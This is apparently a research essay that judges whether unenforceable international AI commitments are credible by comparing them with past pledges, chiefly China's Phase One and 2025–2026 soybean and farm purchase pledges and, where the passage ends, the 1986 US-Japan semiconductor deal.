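# How credible are unenforceable international commitments on AI? Evidence from trade purchase pledges, summit promises and climate pledges

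## What an unenforceable commitment is and how to tell whether it was kept

An unenforceable commitment is a public promise that no court, arbitrator or agreed penalty can make the promiser keep. Governments make such promises to one another at summits, in joint statements and in trade deals, and companies make them to governments. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) draws on databases of more than 3,000 non-binding agreements by the United States alone.

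Most international promises about artificial intelligence are unenforceable. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have told governments that they will test those models for dangers. Governments have promised one another to cooperate on AI safety and to buy or build compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Many of these promises are too recent for anyone to know whether they will be kept, so a forecaster needs a reference class, a group of comparable past cases. The past cases with measured outcomes are mostly in trade, summit diplomacy and climate policy. To use them, a forecaster has to know what sort of promise each one was and what counts as keeping it.

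### Binding, precise, punishable

People often confuse three properties of a promise: whether it is legally binding, whether it is precise, and whether anyone can punish a breach. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) largely separates them by scoring international rules on obligation (whether the rule is legally binding), precision (whether the wording settles what conduct it requires) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret the rule and resolve disputes). The three vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord between East and West, was explicitly non-binding but still moderately precise. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, scores low on all three.

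Delegation is closely related to punishment but distinct from it, because a wronged state can retaliate on its own. A commitment's legal status is therefore a poor guide to the consequences of breaking it. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a binding treaty, but Lawrence and Wong (2017), in *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement*, point out that each country's emissions target under it is voluntary and that its provisions on non-compliance are very weak. In the case of Japanese steel, by contrast, a voluntary promise had a threat behind it. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, recount how the Nixon administration, under pressure from American steelmakers and barred by trade rules from imposing import quotas, got private Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily". The producers had good reason to expect some sort of quota if they refused, and this was probably much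 of the reason they complied. Their promise was still unenforceable in the sense used here, since nobody had agreed a penalty for breaking it.

It can be unclear whether an agreement is legally binding. In May 2026 a committee of the UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that clarifies international law, settled on draft language for non-binding agreements. Its chair explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) that a clause disclaiming legal force is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended, though other provisions can contradict it, and that a label such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the matter. The committee left out private entities, so its definition does not cover a company's promise to a government.

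Vague wording can leave a promise with little content, whether or not it is legally binding. The North Sea states agreed to costly controls on nutrient pollution, but only for pollution reaching "sensitive ecological areas". Britain declared that its North Sea coast contained no such areas, while Norway's parliament put the country's entire coastline in the category (Victor 1997, *Compliance with Environmental Treaties*). Both governments could comply with the same wording, but Britain could do so at almost no cost.

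Abbott and colleagues deliberately left how much a promise requires out of their scheme. The legal scholar Raustiala (2005) includes it in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*. Form covers whether an agreement is legally binding and how breaches are monitored and dealt with. Substance is what the text requires, which may be a demanding change of policy or may only confirm what states already do. Negotiators choose form and substance separately, and strong form often goes with undemanding substance. In 2002, for example, the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on nuclear warheads that wrote down cuts their presidents had already announced. Raustiala also treats an agreement as either legally binding or not, and so objects to calling a treaty clause "soft law" (written norms that states accept without being legally bound) just because it is weakly worded.

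### Three measures of follow-through

Suppose a country, Arland, buys $100 billion of goods a year from Borland. Arland's government promises to raise that by $25 billion next year, to $125 billion. This is a purchase pledge, a government's promise that its country will buy a stated amount of another country's goods. The $100 billion is the baseline, the level from which the promised change is measured. The next year, Arland buys $100 billion again.

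The *share of target reached* is what Arland bought divided by the total it promised (100/125, or 80 percent). The *additional share* is the increase over the baseline divided by the promised increase (0/25, or zero). Arland's minister can say that the country met 80 percent of its commitment, and Borland's opposition can say that it met none, because both calculations are correct.

A buyer that changes nothing still reaches a share of its target equal to the baseline divided by the target, so a small promise on top of large existing trade looks nearly kept from the start. Had Arland promised to increase its purchases by only $10 billion, it would have reached 91 percent of its target without buying anything extra.

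Neither figure shows whether the promise changed anything. Finding out requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what Arland would have bought without the promise. The promise's effect is actual purchases minus that estimate. It can lead to a different conclusion from both of the other measures, as these invented outcomes show (in billions of dollars, all for the same promise).

| Arland bought | Would have bought anyway | Share of target reached | Additional share | Effect of the promise |
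|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80% | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 80% | 0% | +10 |
| 125 | 125 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 90 | 70 | 72% | −40% | +20 |

In the third row, Arland fully keeps its promise, but the promise has no effect. The promise has its largest effect in the last row, where a deep recession hits and Arland misses its target by a wide margin.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual. Where no trustworthy estimate exists, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, suggest two crude substitutes, the level at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend. The additional share in effect uses the first, and it depends heavily on which year the negotiators pick. If Arland had bought only $80 billion the year before, the two governments could take that as the baseline and announce a rise of $45 billion. The target would still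 be $125 billion, but purchases of $100 billion would now give an additional share of 44 percent instead of zero, even though the shipments were the same. The baseline therefore matters a great deal in judging China's 2020 "Phase One" promise to buy more American goods, and climate targets need the same scrutiny.

Many promises don't specify a quantity, so compliance can't be measured as a percentage. A company that promises to publish a safety policy either publishes one or doesn't. If it does, the question is still whether it would have done so anyway and whether the policy changed how it built or released anything.

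Compliance is behaviour that matches the text of a commitment, and effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the commitment caused. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention fully respected their catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Russia met many of its pollution commitments in the 1990s because its economy had shrunk; in Victor's words, "compliance has been achieved without implementation". Its compliance was low where it had to spend money, for instance on monitoring radioactive waste dumped at sea. Chayes and Chayes still think compliance is a fair first proxy for effectiveness. Victor is more sceptical and thinks the two coincide only where goals are clear and the text requires exactly the change that the problem needs, as with an outright ban.

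### Why keep a promise that nobody can enforce

The simplest reason to keep an unenforceable commitment is that the promiser already wanted to do what it promised. Chayes and Chayes add that interests can change while an agreement is being made, as ministries argue over a national position and then bargain abroad. Once a rule exists, officials tend to follow it because that saves them the work of reconsidering, and anyone who proposes openly breaking it has to work hard to persuade colleagues. These arguments are about treaties that took years to negotiate. They apply much less to a headline pledge, a commitment announced as one striking figure or phrase, often before any detailed text exists. Few officials have argued over such a pledge, and there may be no rule yet for them to follow.

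Reciprocity can also sustain a promise, if each side delivers because the other would otherwise stop. So can reputation, if a promiser expects future partners to remember a breach. Both depend on somebody noticing the breach, and in the standard account of international institutions, as the political scientist Dai describes it, institutions supply the information about compliance that lets reciprocity and reputation operate. Reputation can be personal. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), when the diplomats who met to run the system were largely the ones who had drafted it, and would have found violations embarrassing. Guzman observes in *The Design of International Agreements* that features that make a promise more believable also increase the losses from a breach. The parties have to weigh the two,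 and sometimes they will sensibly prefer a weaker promise.

Coordinating on some technical standards requires no penalty, because everyone gains by following the rule as long as others do. A promise to hold back while rivals might not, such as delaying a profitable product for safety tests, is harder to keep, because each party does best by breaking its word while the rest keep theirs. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

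Domestic law and politics may matter more than any of these. Victor considers domestic pressure probably the main reason states adopt voluntary commitments, and notes that campaigners such as Greenpeace act against whaling and dumping at sea on the basis of informal norms as readily as formal ones. Binding treaties have an advantage in domestic law because they usually have to pass through constitutional procedures that softer instruments skip. But states can choose a softer instrument precisely to avoid those procedures. Lawrence and Wong explain that the American negotiators of the Paris Agreement needed voluntary targets to avoid a vote in a hostile Senate. Binding targets might have made it harder for the United States to leave later, but it would very likely not have joined.

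An outside threat, like the one facing Japan's steelmakers, can substitute for any of these motives, but it may also weaken them. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions crowd out voluntary performance.

### Do states keep their promises, or only promise what they will do anyway?

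Chayes and Chayes hold that states have a general propensity to comply with their agreements. They argue that nobody could measure the overall rate of compliance, since there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They instead offer the claim as a working assumption, supported by the motives above and by their view that deliberate violation is rare. They cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane that found only forty interesting cases in two centuries of American foreign relations where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

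When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes look first to ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time that social and economic change takes. Capacity includes more than money. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent must pass laws, write regulations and enforce them, because most of the emissions come from power stations and drivers. Purchase pledges have the same weakness, since ministers make them but companies do the buying. If this diagnosis is right, the main remedies are clearer texts, technical and financial help, and openness about performance, with punishment a much lower priority.

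Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but argue that this proves little. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts in her own district and in a better-funded one, finds equally few, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She misses that the under-rehearsed orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which promises to make, and seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to break. This selection effect, in which states mostly promise what they already intend to do, could produce high compliance without any state having changed course. Keohane's forty cases fit this reading equally well, since there may be so few because states rarely make inconvenient commitments.

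Downs and colleagues focus on an agreement's depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries that each have a 100 percent tariff agree to cut it. Larger cuts bring larger gains, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, while even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding that deeper promises need heavier punishment is meant to apply generally.

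The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is decent, though not decisive. In the first strategic arms agreement of the 1970s, the superpowers froze their land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second left room for total warheads and bombs to grow by 50 to 70 percent. As trade commitments deepened, governments strengthened enforcement. A losing country could veto the ruling against it under GATT, but only a unanimous vote can block a ruling at its successor, the World Trade Organization. However, the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts and had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that there is "no easy answer" to this, then suggest that the Soviet collapse had changed what Moscow would have done without a treaty. That is plausible, but if every deep agreement can be discounted this way, their argument becomes hard to refute.

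Whether the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals counts as effective depends on what countries would have done without it. Lawrence and Wong list the ozone agreements among the binding treaties regarded as effective, but Downs and colleagues call the protocol shallow because most of the emission cuts came before ratification.

The two views predict different failures. If Chayes and Chayes are right, failures should cluster where the text is vague or the promiser lacks the means, and clarification or help should repair them. If Downs and colleagues are right, failures should cluster where keeping the promise requires a large sacrifice, even when the promise is clear and the state is capable, and only penalties should help. The warships built under the interwar Washington Naval Treaty support Downs and colleagues, because several powers exceeded plain tonnage limits and neither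 confusion nor incapacity explains it. The evidence from oil tankers is less clear. For decades tankers discharged oil at several times the legal limit. From 1978, governments required separate ballast tanks and could detain ships that lacked the certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, but the new rule was also far easier to check than the old one, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

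Purchase pledges allow a sharper test, because governments control some purchases directly and can only encourage others. A shortfall looks like limited capacity if it is confined to private buyers, and more like a choice if it extends to state-owned companies. A high average compliance score for G7 and G20 summits may come from easy promises, so it has to be checked against how much each promise required. Binding and non-binding promises are also hard to compare, because governments choose the form as well as the content and may keep the binding form for what they are sure they can deliver. Lawrence and Wong report that studies comparing the two are inconclusive, but that precise wording is associated with higher compliance. That could also be selection, if negotiators write precisely when they already know what they are going to do.

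## China's promises to buy American goods, 2020 to 2026

By Washington's account, China has promised the United States three times since 2020 to buy stated amounts of American goods. Customs officials in both countries record trade, so these pledges are easier to check than most international promises. Even so, officials and analysts disagree about how well China has kept them.

The earliest of the three promises came out of a trade war. During President Trump's first term, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3 percent to over 19 percent, and the average Chinese tariff on American goods rose from 8 percent to more than 20 percent, according to *The US–China trade war and Phase One agreement* (Bown 2021). The two governments announced a truce in December 2019 and signed it on 15 January 2020 as the Phase One agreement, whose most prominent term was China's pledge to buy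 American goods.

### A $200 billion promise on three measures

China promised to buy at least $200 billion more of listed American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. That meant buying $227.9 billion in 2020 and $274.5 billion in 2021, a total of $502.4 billion. The 2017 baseline was about $151 billion, so China would have had to buy some 80 percent more in 2021 than in 2017. A week after the signing, Trump said in Davos that the extra purchases "could be closer to $300 billion".

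China bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of the target, according to the final tally in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown 2022). If China had repeated its 2017 purchases in both years, it would have reached 60 percent. It fell $13.6 billion short of that baseline, so its additional purchases were about minus 7 percent of the extra $200 billion it had promised.

The promise's effect is harder to measure. Bown estimates that American exports would have been $26 billion higher in 2020 and $39 billion higher in 2021 if American sales of the listed goods had kept pace with China's imports of them from the whole world since 2018, and if services had grown as fast as American services exports did generally. This scenario has neither a trade war nor a deal. Measuring the promise's own effect requires a comparison with a continued trade war or a truce without purchase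 targets, which Bown's figures don't directly provide.

Bown's estimate of American exporters' loss was 20 percent in 2019, before the deal, then 18 percent in 2020 and 23 percent in 2021, so they recovered almost none of it once the promise took effect. The listed products did better than goods outside the deal, which had made up 27 percent of American goods exports to China in 2017, but Bown finds that falling sales of the unlisted goods cancelled out any gains in the listed ones. Chinese buyers may just have switched to the goods that counted towards the promise.

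The sector results vary widely. The percentages are Bown's, except energy's 5 percent share of trade, which is what the other sectors leave over.

| Sector | Share of listed exports in 2017 | Share of target reached, 2020–21 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 14% | 83% | Recovered to the 2017 level, with soybeans over 30% short of target |
| Manufacturing | 44% | 59% | Medical supplies and chips grew, cars and aircraft slumped |
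| Cars (part of manufacturing) | | 39% | Carmakers moved production out of the United States |
| Aircraft (part of manufacturing) | | 18% | Boeing's 737 MAX was out of service for most of the period |
| Services | 37% | 52% | Travel collapsed |
| Energy | 5% | 37% | Sales in 2021 were more than double the pre-trade-war level |

These shares are a poor measure of how much buying changed. Energy sales grew faster than those of any other broad sector but had the lowest share, because the negotiators had set a huge target relative to the small existing trade. Agriculture had the highest share mostly because sales recovered to their earlier level.

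### Why the buying fell short

Covid-19 explains the services result well, because travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China, and both tourism and business travel fell 90 percent in 2020. Services were arguably the most reasonable part of the deal, since the promised increase was modest, tariffs had not hit them directly and sales were already above the 2017 level.

The pandemic explains much less of the goods result. China's imports from the world were flat in 2020, and its goods imports rose 31 percent in 2021, so Chinese buyers were buying from other countries instead. Inflation should have made the targets easier to meet, because they were set in dollars and China's import prices rose 22 percent between December 2019 and October 2021. In his 2021 paper, Bown found that goods purchases fell more than 40 percent short in the first year, and he thought the pandemic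 was too simple an explanation.

A second problem was that the deal required China to buy more American goods but left most tariffs in place. The law firm Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020) noted that the text contained no Chinese commitment to cut retaliatory tariffs, although China needed to cut or waive them to reach the targets. The United States kept its 25 percent tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese imports. Beijing did offer its own firms tariff exemptions from 2020, through a process that Bown describes as opaque, but it had also cut its average tariff on other countries' goods from 8 to 6 percent. He suspects that the remaining tariffs shifted what demand there was for American goods from private to state-owned firms.

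Trump's 2018 tariffs raised the price of imported car parts, and China retaliated with tariffs on finished vehicles, so companies such as Tesla and BMW moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States. China lifted its extra car tariffs in early 2019, but US car exports to China did not recover.

Aircraft sales had collapsed before the deal, when regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. China cancelled orders in April 2020. Orders as well as deliveries counted under the agreement, so Chinese airlines could have ordered planes that Boeing would build years later. But by the end of 2021 nobody had announced any additional orders. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said Beijing was preventing the purchase of "tens of billions of dollars" of Boeing planes, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in November 2021.

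Some of the failure in energy was foreseeable. Bown cites a Bloomberg report that American producers told the administration in January 2020 that they lacked the capacity to supply the promised amounts. The schedule made the whole commitment harder to meet, because China had promised about $77 billion of extra purchases in 2020 and about $123 billion in 2021. By the end of June 2020 it had bought only 54 percent of the pro-rated target, so it would have had to make up that shortfall as well as meet the larger target for 2021.

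Several of the successes also had little to do with the promise. China was already buying more American pork in 2019 because African swine fever had killed so many of its pigs, and it bought about five times as much pork from other countries as it had in 2017. Its corn and wheat imports rose after it began to comply with a World Trade Organization ruling on its import quotas. Chinese firms stockpiled American chips and chipmaking equipment because they feared the United States would cut off their supply.

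Neither of the two general accounts of broken promises fits all of this. The shortfalls in energy and travel look like the limited capacity that Chayes and Chayes emphasise. The overall pattern fits Downs and colleagues' account better, since the promise required China to buy far more than it already did, and purchases fell furthest short in sectors where that gap was greatest or trade had already broken down. Aircraft are the best test of whether Beijing was unwilling or unable, because it could have approved orders without taking delivery of any planes. If Raimondo was right, Beijing was unwilling, though the 737 MAX's safety record gave it a defensible reason.

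### A dispute chapter with no judge

Phase One was a legally binding agreement with precise annual targets, so it should have been more credible than the summit announcements that came later. It also had a dispute process. A government with a complaint took it to a designated office on the other side, then to deputy ministers, and finally to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they could not settle it, the complaining government could suspend one of its own obligations or take another "proportionate" measure, such as a tariff. The other government could accept this as good faith and not retaliate, or call it bad faith and leave the agreement. No court or arbitrator was involved. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the purchase pledge scored high on obligation and precision and close to zero on delegation.

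Neither the Trump nor the Biden administration used the procedure to punish the shortfall. In November 2021, with the targets about to expire, American officials were urging China to comply, but it was unclear what they would do if it did not.

The United States had good reasons not to penalize China for falling short. The agreement allowed for market conditions to affect purchases, and the pandemic gave China an obvious excuse. The available penalty was also weak, because tariffs already covered most of the goods that Washington might have threatened to tax, and Bown points to numerous studies showing that those tariffs raised costs for American consumers and companies. China could also have responded to any penalty by leaving the agreement, and the United States would then have lost the parts it still valued, including easier access for its farm exports and Chinese commitments on intellectual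 property.

### Which farm gains lasted

Agriculture was the best-performing sector, and researchers have followed it for longest. *Assessing the 2020 U.S.-China Phase One Agreement* (Arita, Gale and colleagues, June 2026), by agricultural economists at North Dakota State University, reviews the agreement to judge what to expect from China's newer pledges. American farm exports to China recovered to $26.4 billion in 2020 and $32.8 billion in 2021, which the paper puts at roughly 80 percent of the two-year farm target, close to Bown's figure. China also carried out most of the agricultural commitments that had deadlines.

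They find that the most durable gains came in beef, poultry and tree nuts, where China had changed its rules on which products it would let in. Gains in corn, wheat, soybeans and cotton were larger but less durable, because they depended on tariff waivers, state-directed buying, Chinese demand and competitors' supplies. They estimate a significant overall improvement in access to the Chinese market, which peaked in 2022 and had mostly disappeared by 2024. The second trade war had not yet begun, so new tariffs cannot explain the decline.

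American farm exports to China reached a record of nearly $38 billion in 2022, but this was partly luck. Chinese farmers needed feed to rebuild their pig herds after the swine fever, as the North Dakota economists point out in a report that Pro Farmer summarises.

Forecasters can usefully distinguish rule changes, which keep working without a new decision to honour them, from purchase targets, which need new buying decisions every season. But rule changes can also be undermined. Arita and colleagues record lapsed registrations for American beef plants and rising customs rejections of American food, and Beijing did not renew the listings of more than 400 beef plants until May 2026, as part of another deal.

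### Twelve million tons of soybeans, ordered or shipped

In 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs on China, China retaliated, and Chinese buyers nearly stopped buying American soybeans. American farm exports to China fell to their lowest level since 2007, according to the *NDSU Agricultural Trade Monitor* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China made a new promise to buy at least 12 million metric tons of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025, and at least 25 million metric tons in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028.

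Whether China kept the first part of that promise depends on the date and on what one counts. Fortune (2025) reported on New Year's Eve that China had bought about two-thirds of the 12 million tons. By then American officials had "clarified" that the real deadline was the end of February. *How Might the Trump-Xi Summit Impact U.S. Farmers?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports instead that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, relaxed the deadline in December to the end of the "growing season". In late January soybean traders said that Chinese buyers had ordered the full 12 million tons, for shipment between December and May. Purchases recorded by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) never quite reached that total.

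| Count | Million tons | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by the original deadline, 31 December 2025 | about 8 | about 67% |
| Orders that traders reported by late January 2026 | 12 | 100% |
| Purchases in USDA data to 30 April 2026 | 11.8 | 98% |
| Shipments in USDA data to 30 April 2026 | 10.6 | 88% |

Traders' reports of orders tend to give the earliest and highest figures, because they include purchases that have not yet shipped and that buyers can still postpone or cancel. China missed the target as the White House worded it, but on a looser reading it kept the promise a few weeks late. The officials who moved the deadline had negotiated the deal, so they had a strong incentive to prefer the looser reading.

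These American soybean purchases are the hardest in this history to explain without a promise, and China probably would not have made them otherwise. In early November 2025 Chinese ports held a record 10.3 million tons of soybeans, Brazilian beans were cheaper, and Chinese processors lost money on American ones even with a tariff waiver, according to the trade publication OFI Magazine. Commercial buyers stayed away from American beans while state-owned firms bought them. One market participant quoted in Farm Policy News' *China Buys Nearly 1 Million Tons of US Soybeans* (2025) described the buying as simply "a commitment to buy U.S. soybeans".

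The effect looks smaller next to the earlier loss of exports, because China was mostly reversing part of its own boycott. Luck, Grant-Chapman and Nguyen (2025) calculated in *China's Latest Soybean Purchase Agreement Falls Short of Replacing Lost U.S. Exports* that even if China had bought the full promised amount within 2025, U.S. soybean exports to China that year would have been 32 percent below the 2024 level and the lowest since 2018.

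### Twenty-five million tons and $17 billion

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the White House announced that China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year from 2026 through 2028, on top of its soybean pledge, with the 2026 amount prorated (DTN, *China to Buy $17 Billion in Ag Products*, 2026). Both pledges covered American farm goods and were made under the same truce, but by late 2026 they were going very differently.

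China's purchases of American soybeans started slowly. In June China imported 13.7 percent more soybeans from Brazil than a year earlier and 20.6 percent fewer from the United States (Patrick 2026, *Brazil widens lead over US in China's soybean market despite Trump-Xi deal*). Purchases picked up ahead of Xi's visit to Washington in September, and by 11 September they had reached nearly half of the 25-million-ton target. On 17 November, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* (Good 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that China was close to meeting the target.

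Shipments are further behind than purchases. American soybean exports to China fell 33 percent to 14.5 million tons in the fiscal year from October 2025 to September 2026, according to *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026). American ports therefore shipped at most 14.5 million tons to China in the first nine months of 2026. To reach 25 million within the calendar year, they would have to load at least another 10.5 million between October and December, or about 800,000 tons a week. This is possible, since they loaded 1.59 million tons for China in the week to 29 October and about 690,000 in the week to 12 November.

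But some of those 14.5 million tons were late deliveries on the 2025 pledge. If each ton counts toward only one year's pledge, China owes 37 million tons in total by the end of 2026. To reach that total, ports would need to load more than 1.7 million tons every week of the last quarter. China would almost certainly fall short. The White House has not said which count it will use. If 2025 is a guide, American officials will count orders.

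The USDA's weekly figures do not settle the matter either, because they follow the marketing season, which opens in September, and leave out soybeans that China ordered and received earlier in 2026. *China Drives 80% Jump in U.S. Soybean Export Commitments* (Good, 2026) reports that the figures showed 17.2 million tons of orders from China by 12 November, up from 364,000 tons a year earlier.

China is doing much worse on its $17 billion pledge. According to a Reuters analysis of Chinese customs data, relayed by the Iowa radio station KXEL in *Chinese buying of U.S. farm goods remains weak* (2026), China bought $7.2 billion of American farm goods other than soybeans between January and September and was heading for its lowest annual total in seven years. By early November, the USDA had reported no sales of American wheat or corn to China in the current marketing year. American beef had regained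 access to the Chinese market, but high prices and weak Chinese demand kept shipments low.

It is unclear exactly how far behind China is, because no one has said when the purchase period began. If it began with the announcement in mid-May, the pro-rated target for 2026 is about $10.6 billion. At its average monthly rate from January to September, China would buy about $6 billion from mid-May through December, or 57 percent of the target, by coincidence the same share as under Phase One. But the period may begin only when China's planned tariff cuts take effect, according to a Reuters report quoted in *China's US Soybean Buying Masks Broader Farm Trade Weakness* (Good, 2026). In that case, no purchases are due yet. At the end of November 2026, both pledges had a month left in their first year and two more years of targets to follow.

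### Why soybeans did better

The most important difference is probably how much each pledge required. Before 2018 China bought 30 to 36 million tons of American soybeans a year, and by 2023 and 2024 it was buying 22 to 25 million. Arita, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Implications of New U.S.-China Deal, Soybean Commitments, Port Fee Suspension* that the 25-million-ton target "codifies this reduced baseline". They approve of this, and contrast it with Phase One's "aspirational" targets. In calendar 2024 the United States shipped 26.8 million tons to China, so China could meet the target by buying slightly less than it had the year before the second trade war. The target looks large only compared with 2025, when China had nearly stopped buying.

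The $17 billion pledge covers farm goods other than soybeans. CSIS's figures imply that American farm exports to China were about $25 billion in 2024 and that soybeans made up half, which leaves under $13 billion for other goods. The pledge would raise exports of those goods by about a third over 2024 and to more than double their 2025 level. In *Latest U.S.-China Agriculture Talks Expand Purchasing Pledges Beyond Soybeans* (May 2026), CSIS judged that China would probably have to buy less from some combination of Argentina, Australia, Brazil and Canada. American exports of these goods were as large in the 2022 boom, but China no longer has a depleted pig herd to rebuild, and its own corn and wheat harvests are growing.

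The pledges are also worded differently. Arita, Kim and colleagues prefer targets in tons because price swings cannot distort them. Crude oil prices briefly turned negative in April 2020 and by late 2021 had doubled in a year, which changed the value of energy sales under Phase One regardless of how many barrels China bought. Such swings can make a buyer's record against a dollar target look better as easily as worse, and the unit probably matters less than how clearly a pledge defines the goods and the period. "Soybeans in 2026" is one crop over one period, and traders can follow purchases week by week. The $17 billion pledge covers an unspecified mixture of goods from an unspecified date, so it is hard for either side to show that the other is wrong.

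State-owned firms bought the soybeans in late 2025. By late September 2026, *China Cuts Tariffs On US Farm Goods, But Soybeans Remain Excluded* (Pandey, 2026) reported that they had bought more than 12 million tons. Beijing can order these firms to buy at a loss. Analysts told Reuters that the $17 billion target would be difficult to meet unless Beijing ordered state buyers to buy toward it as well. Beijing evidently could do so but had not, which looks much more like a choice than a lack of capacity.

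The price and supply of Brazilian soybeans offer another explanation for China's buying of American ones in 2026. Arita, Kim and colleagues show that Chinese purchases of American soybeans closely follow the price gap with Brazilian ones. Between 2020 and 2024 American beans typically cost $20 a ton more, and Chinese buying surged when the premium fell below that. They suggested watching the gap to see whether China was buying because of its commitment or because of the price. In November 2025 China bought American beans despite the unfavourable price. The burst of buying in September 2026 looks political because it came just before a summit, but China Economic Review's *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit* (2026) notes that it also coincided with dwindling stocks in Brazil. Some of the progress towards the 25 million tons would therefore probably have happened without any pledge.

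The lack of formal confirmation from Beijing, which commentators often point out, cannot explain why China has done less to meet the $17 billion pledge than the soybean one. The Chinese commerce ministry has spoken only of "guiding targets" for expanding farm trade in both directions, with no figure attached, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国采购美国农产品进度缓慢* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. But as of late September 2026, Beijing had not confirmed the soybean figures either, which left it free to do as it liked in both cases, and it was still buying soybeans.

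Tariffs explain part of the gap. In September the two governments agreed on reciprocal tariff cuts, and China said it would cut its duties on wheat, corn, meat, dairy and most other American farm goods, but not the 13 percent duty on soybeans. EconoTimes' *China Ties Expanded U.S. Farm Buying to Reciprocal Tariff Cuts* (2026) reports that on 5 November Huang Ling, a commerce ministry spokesperson, made further increases in farm purchases conditional on those cuts. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) records no tariff changes from the talks. A private importer of American corn has good reason to wait for the cut, while state soybean buyers, who expect no cut, have been paying the duty or working around it. So tariffs matter most where Beijing leaves the buying to companies, as was the case under Phase One.

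Two pledges are too few to show how much size, wording, buyers and tariffs each contributed, because all four factors favor the same outcome.

### Buying a truce

Defenders of these deals can argue that their main benefit was easing the trade war, not increasing purchases. Bown, a harsh critic of the $200 billion pledge, still says that Phase One "did halt" Trump's "spiraling trade war". The 2025 truce suspended the retaliatory tariffs that China had imposed on American farm goods since March of that year. Farm Policy News' *China's Retaliatory Tariffs Cost US Ag Exporters $15 Billion, Study Says* reports the North Dakota economists' estimate that China's 2025 tariffs cost American farm exporters about $15 billion over a year. If a showy purchase pledge helps a president win support at home for a truce, it may be worth having even if China buys little.

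This is a fair argument, and by its standard a forecaster would ask whether the truce held. Phase One does better on that than on purchases. But it left most of the tariffs in place, and Bown thinks it did little to reduce the uncertainty that was discouraging companies from investing. He estimates that exporters lost slightly less in 2020 than in 2019, but more in 2021. It is also unknown whether the truces needed purchase targets, since the governments could have suspended tariffs without them.

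Unmet targets can also put a truce at risk. In September 2026 Trump and Xi extended the truce only briefly, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). They also made statements about AI at their meetings that month and in November. In November Washington warned Beijing to honour the truce, amid frustration over farm purchases and rare earths, the metals that China supplies for magnets and electronics. China was holding back purchases until it got the tariff cuts. By 20 November analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) were listing the unfinished tariff deal and new American restrictions on AI chips among the main threats to the truce.

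## Japan's 1986 promise on foreign chips and the record of US-Japan trade agreements

Japan offered the United States a share of a market in 1986, whereas China promised to buy stated amounts of American goods. In a secret letter, Japan agreed that foreign companies could win slightly more than 20 percent of computer chip sales in Japan within five years. Japan denied that this was a promise, but the United States treated it as one and imposed tariffs on Japan for breaking it. Foreign companies passed 20 percent about a year late. The Clinton administration then praised the deal as a model for other industries.

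### What Japan signed

In 1984 American chipmakers made 83 percent of chip sales in their home market and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan (Irwin 1996, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*). Their lobby group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, took this as a sign of hidden barriers. In 1985 it petitioned the government under Section 301, the American law that allows retaliation against foreign trade practices Washington considers unfair. The association could not name any barrier the Japanese government still maintained. Washington's real leverage came from three other cases, in which American officials had found, at least provisionally, that Japanese firms were "dumping" memory chips, or selling them below a fair price. Some firms faced duties of more than 100 percent. Japan settled shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986.

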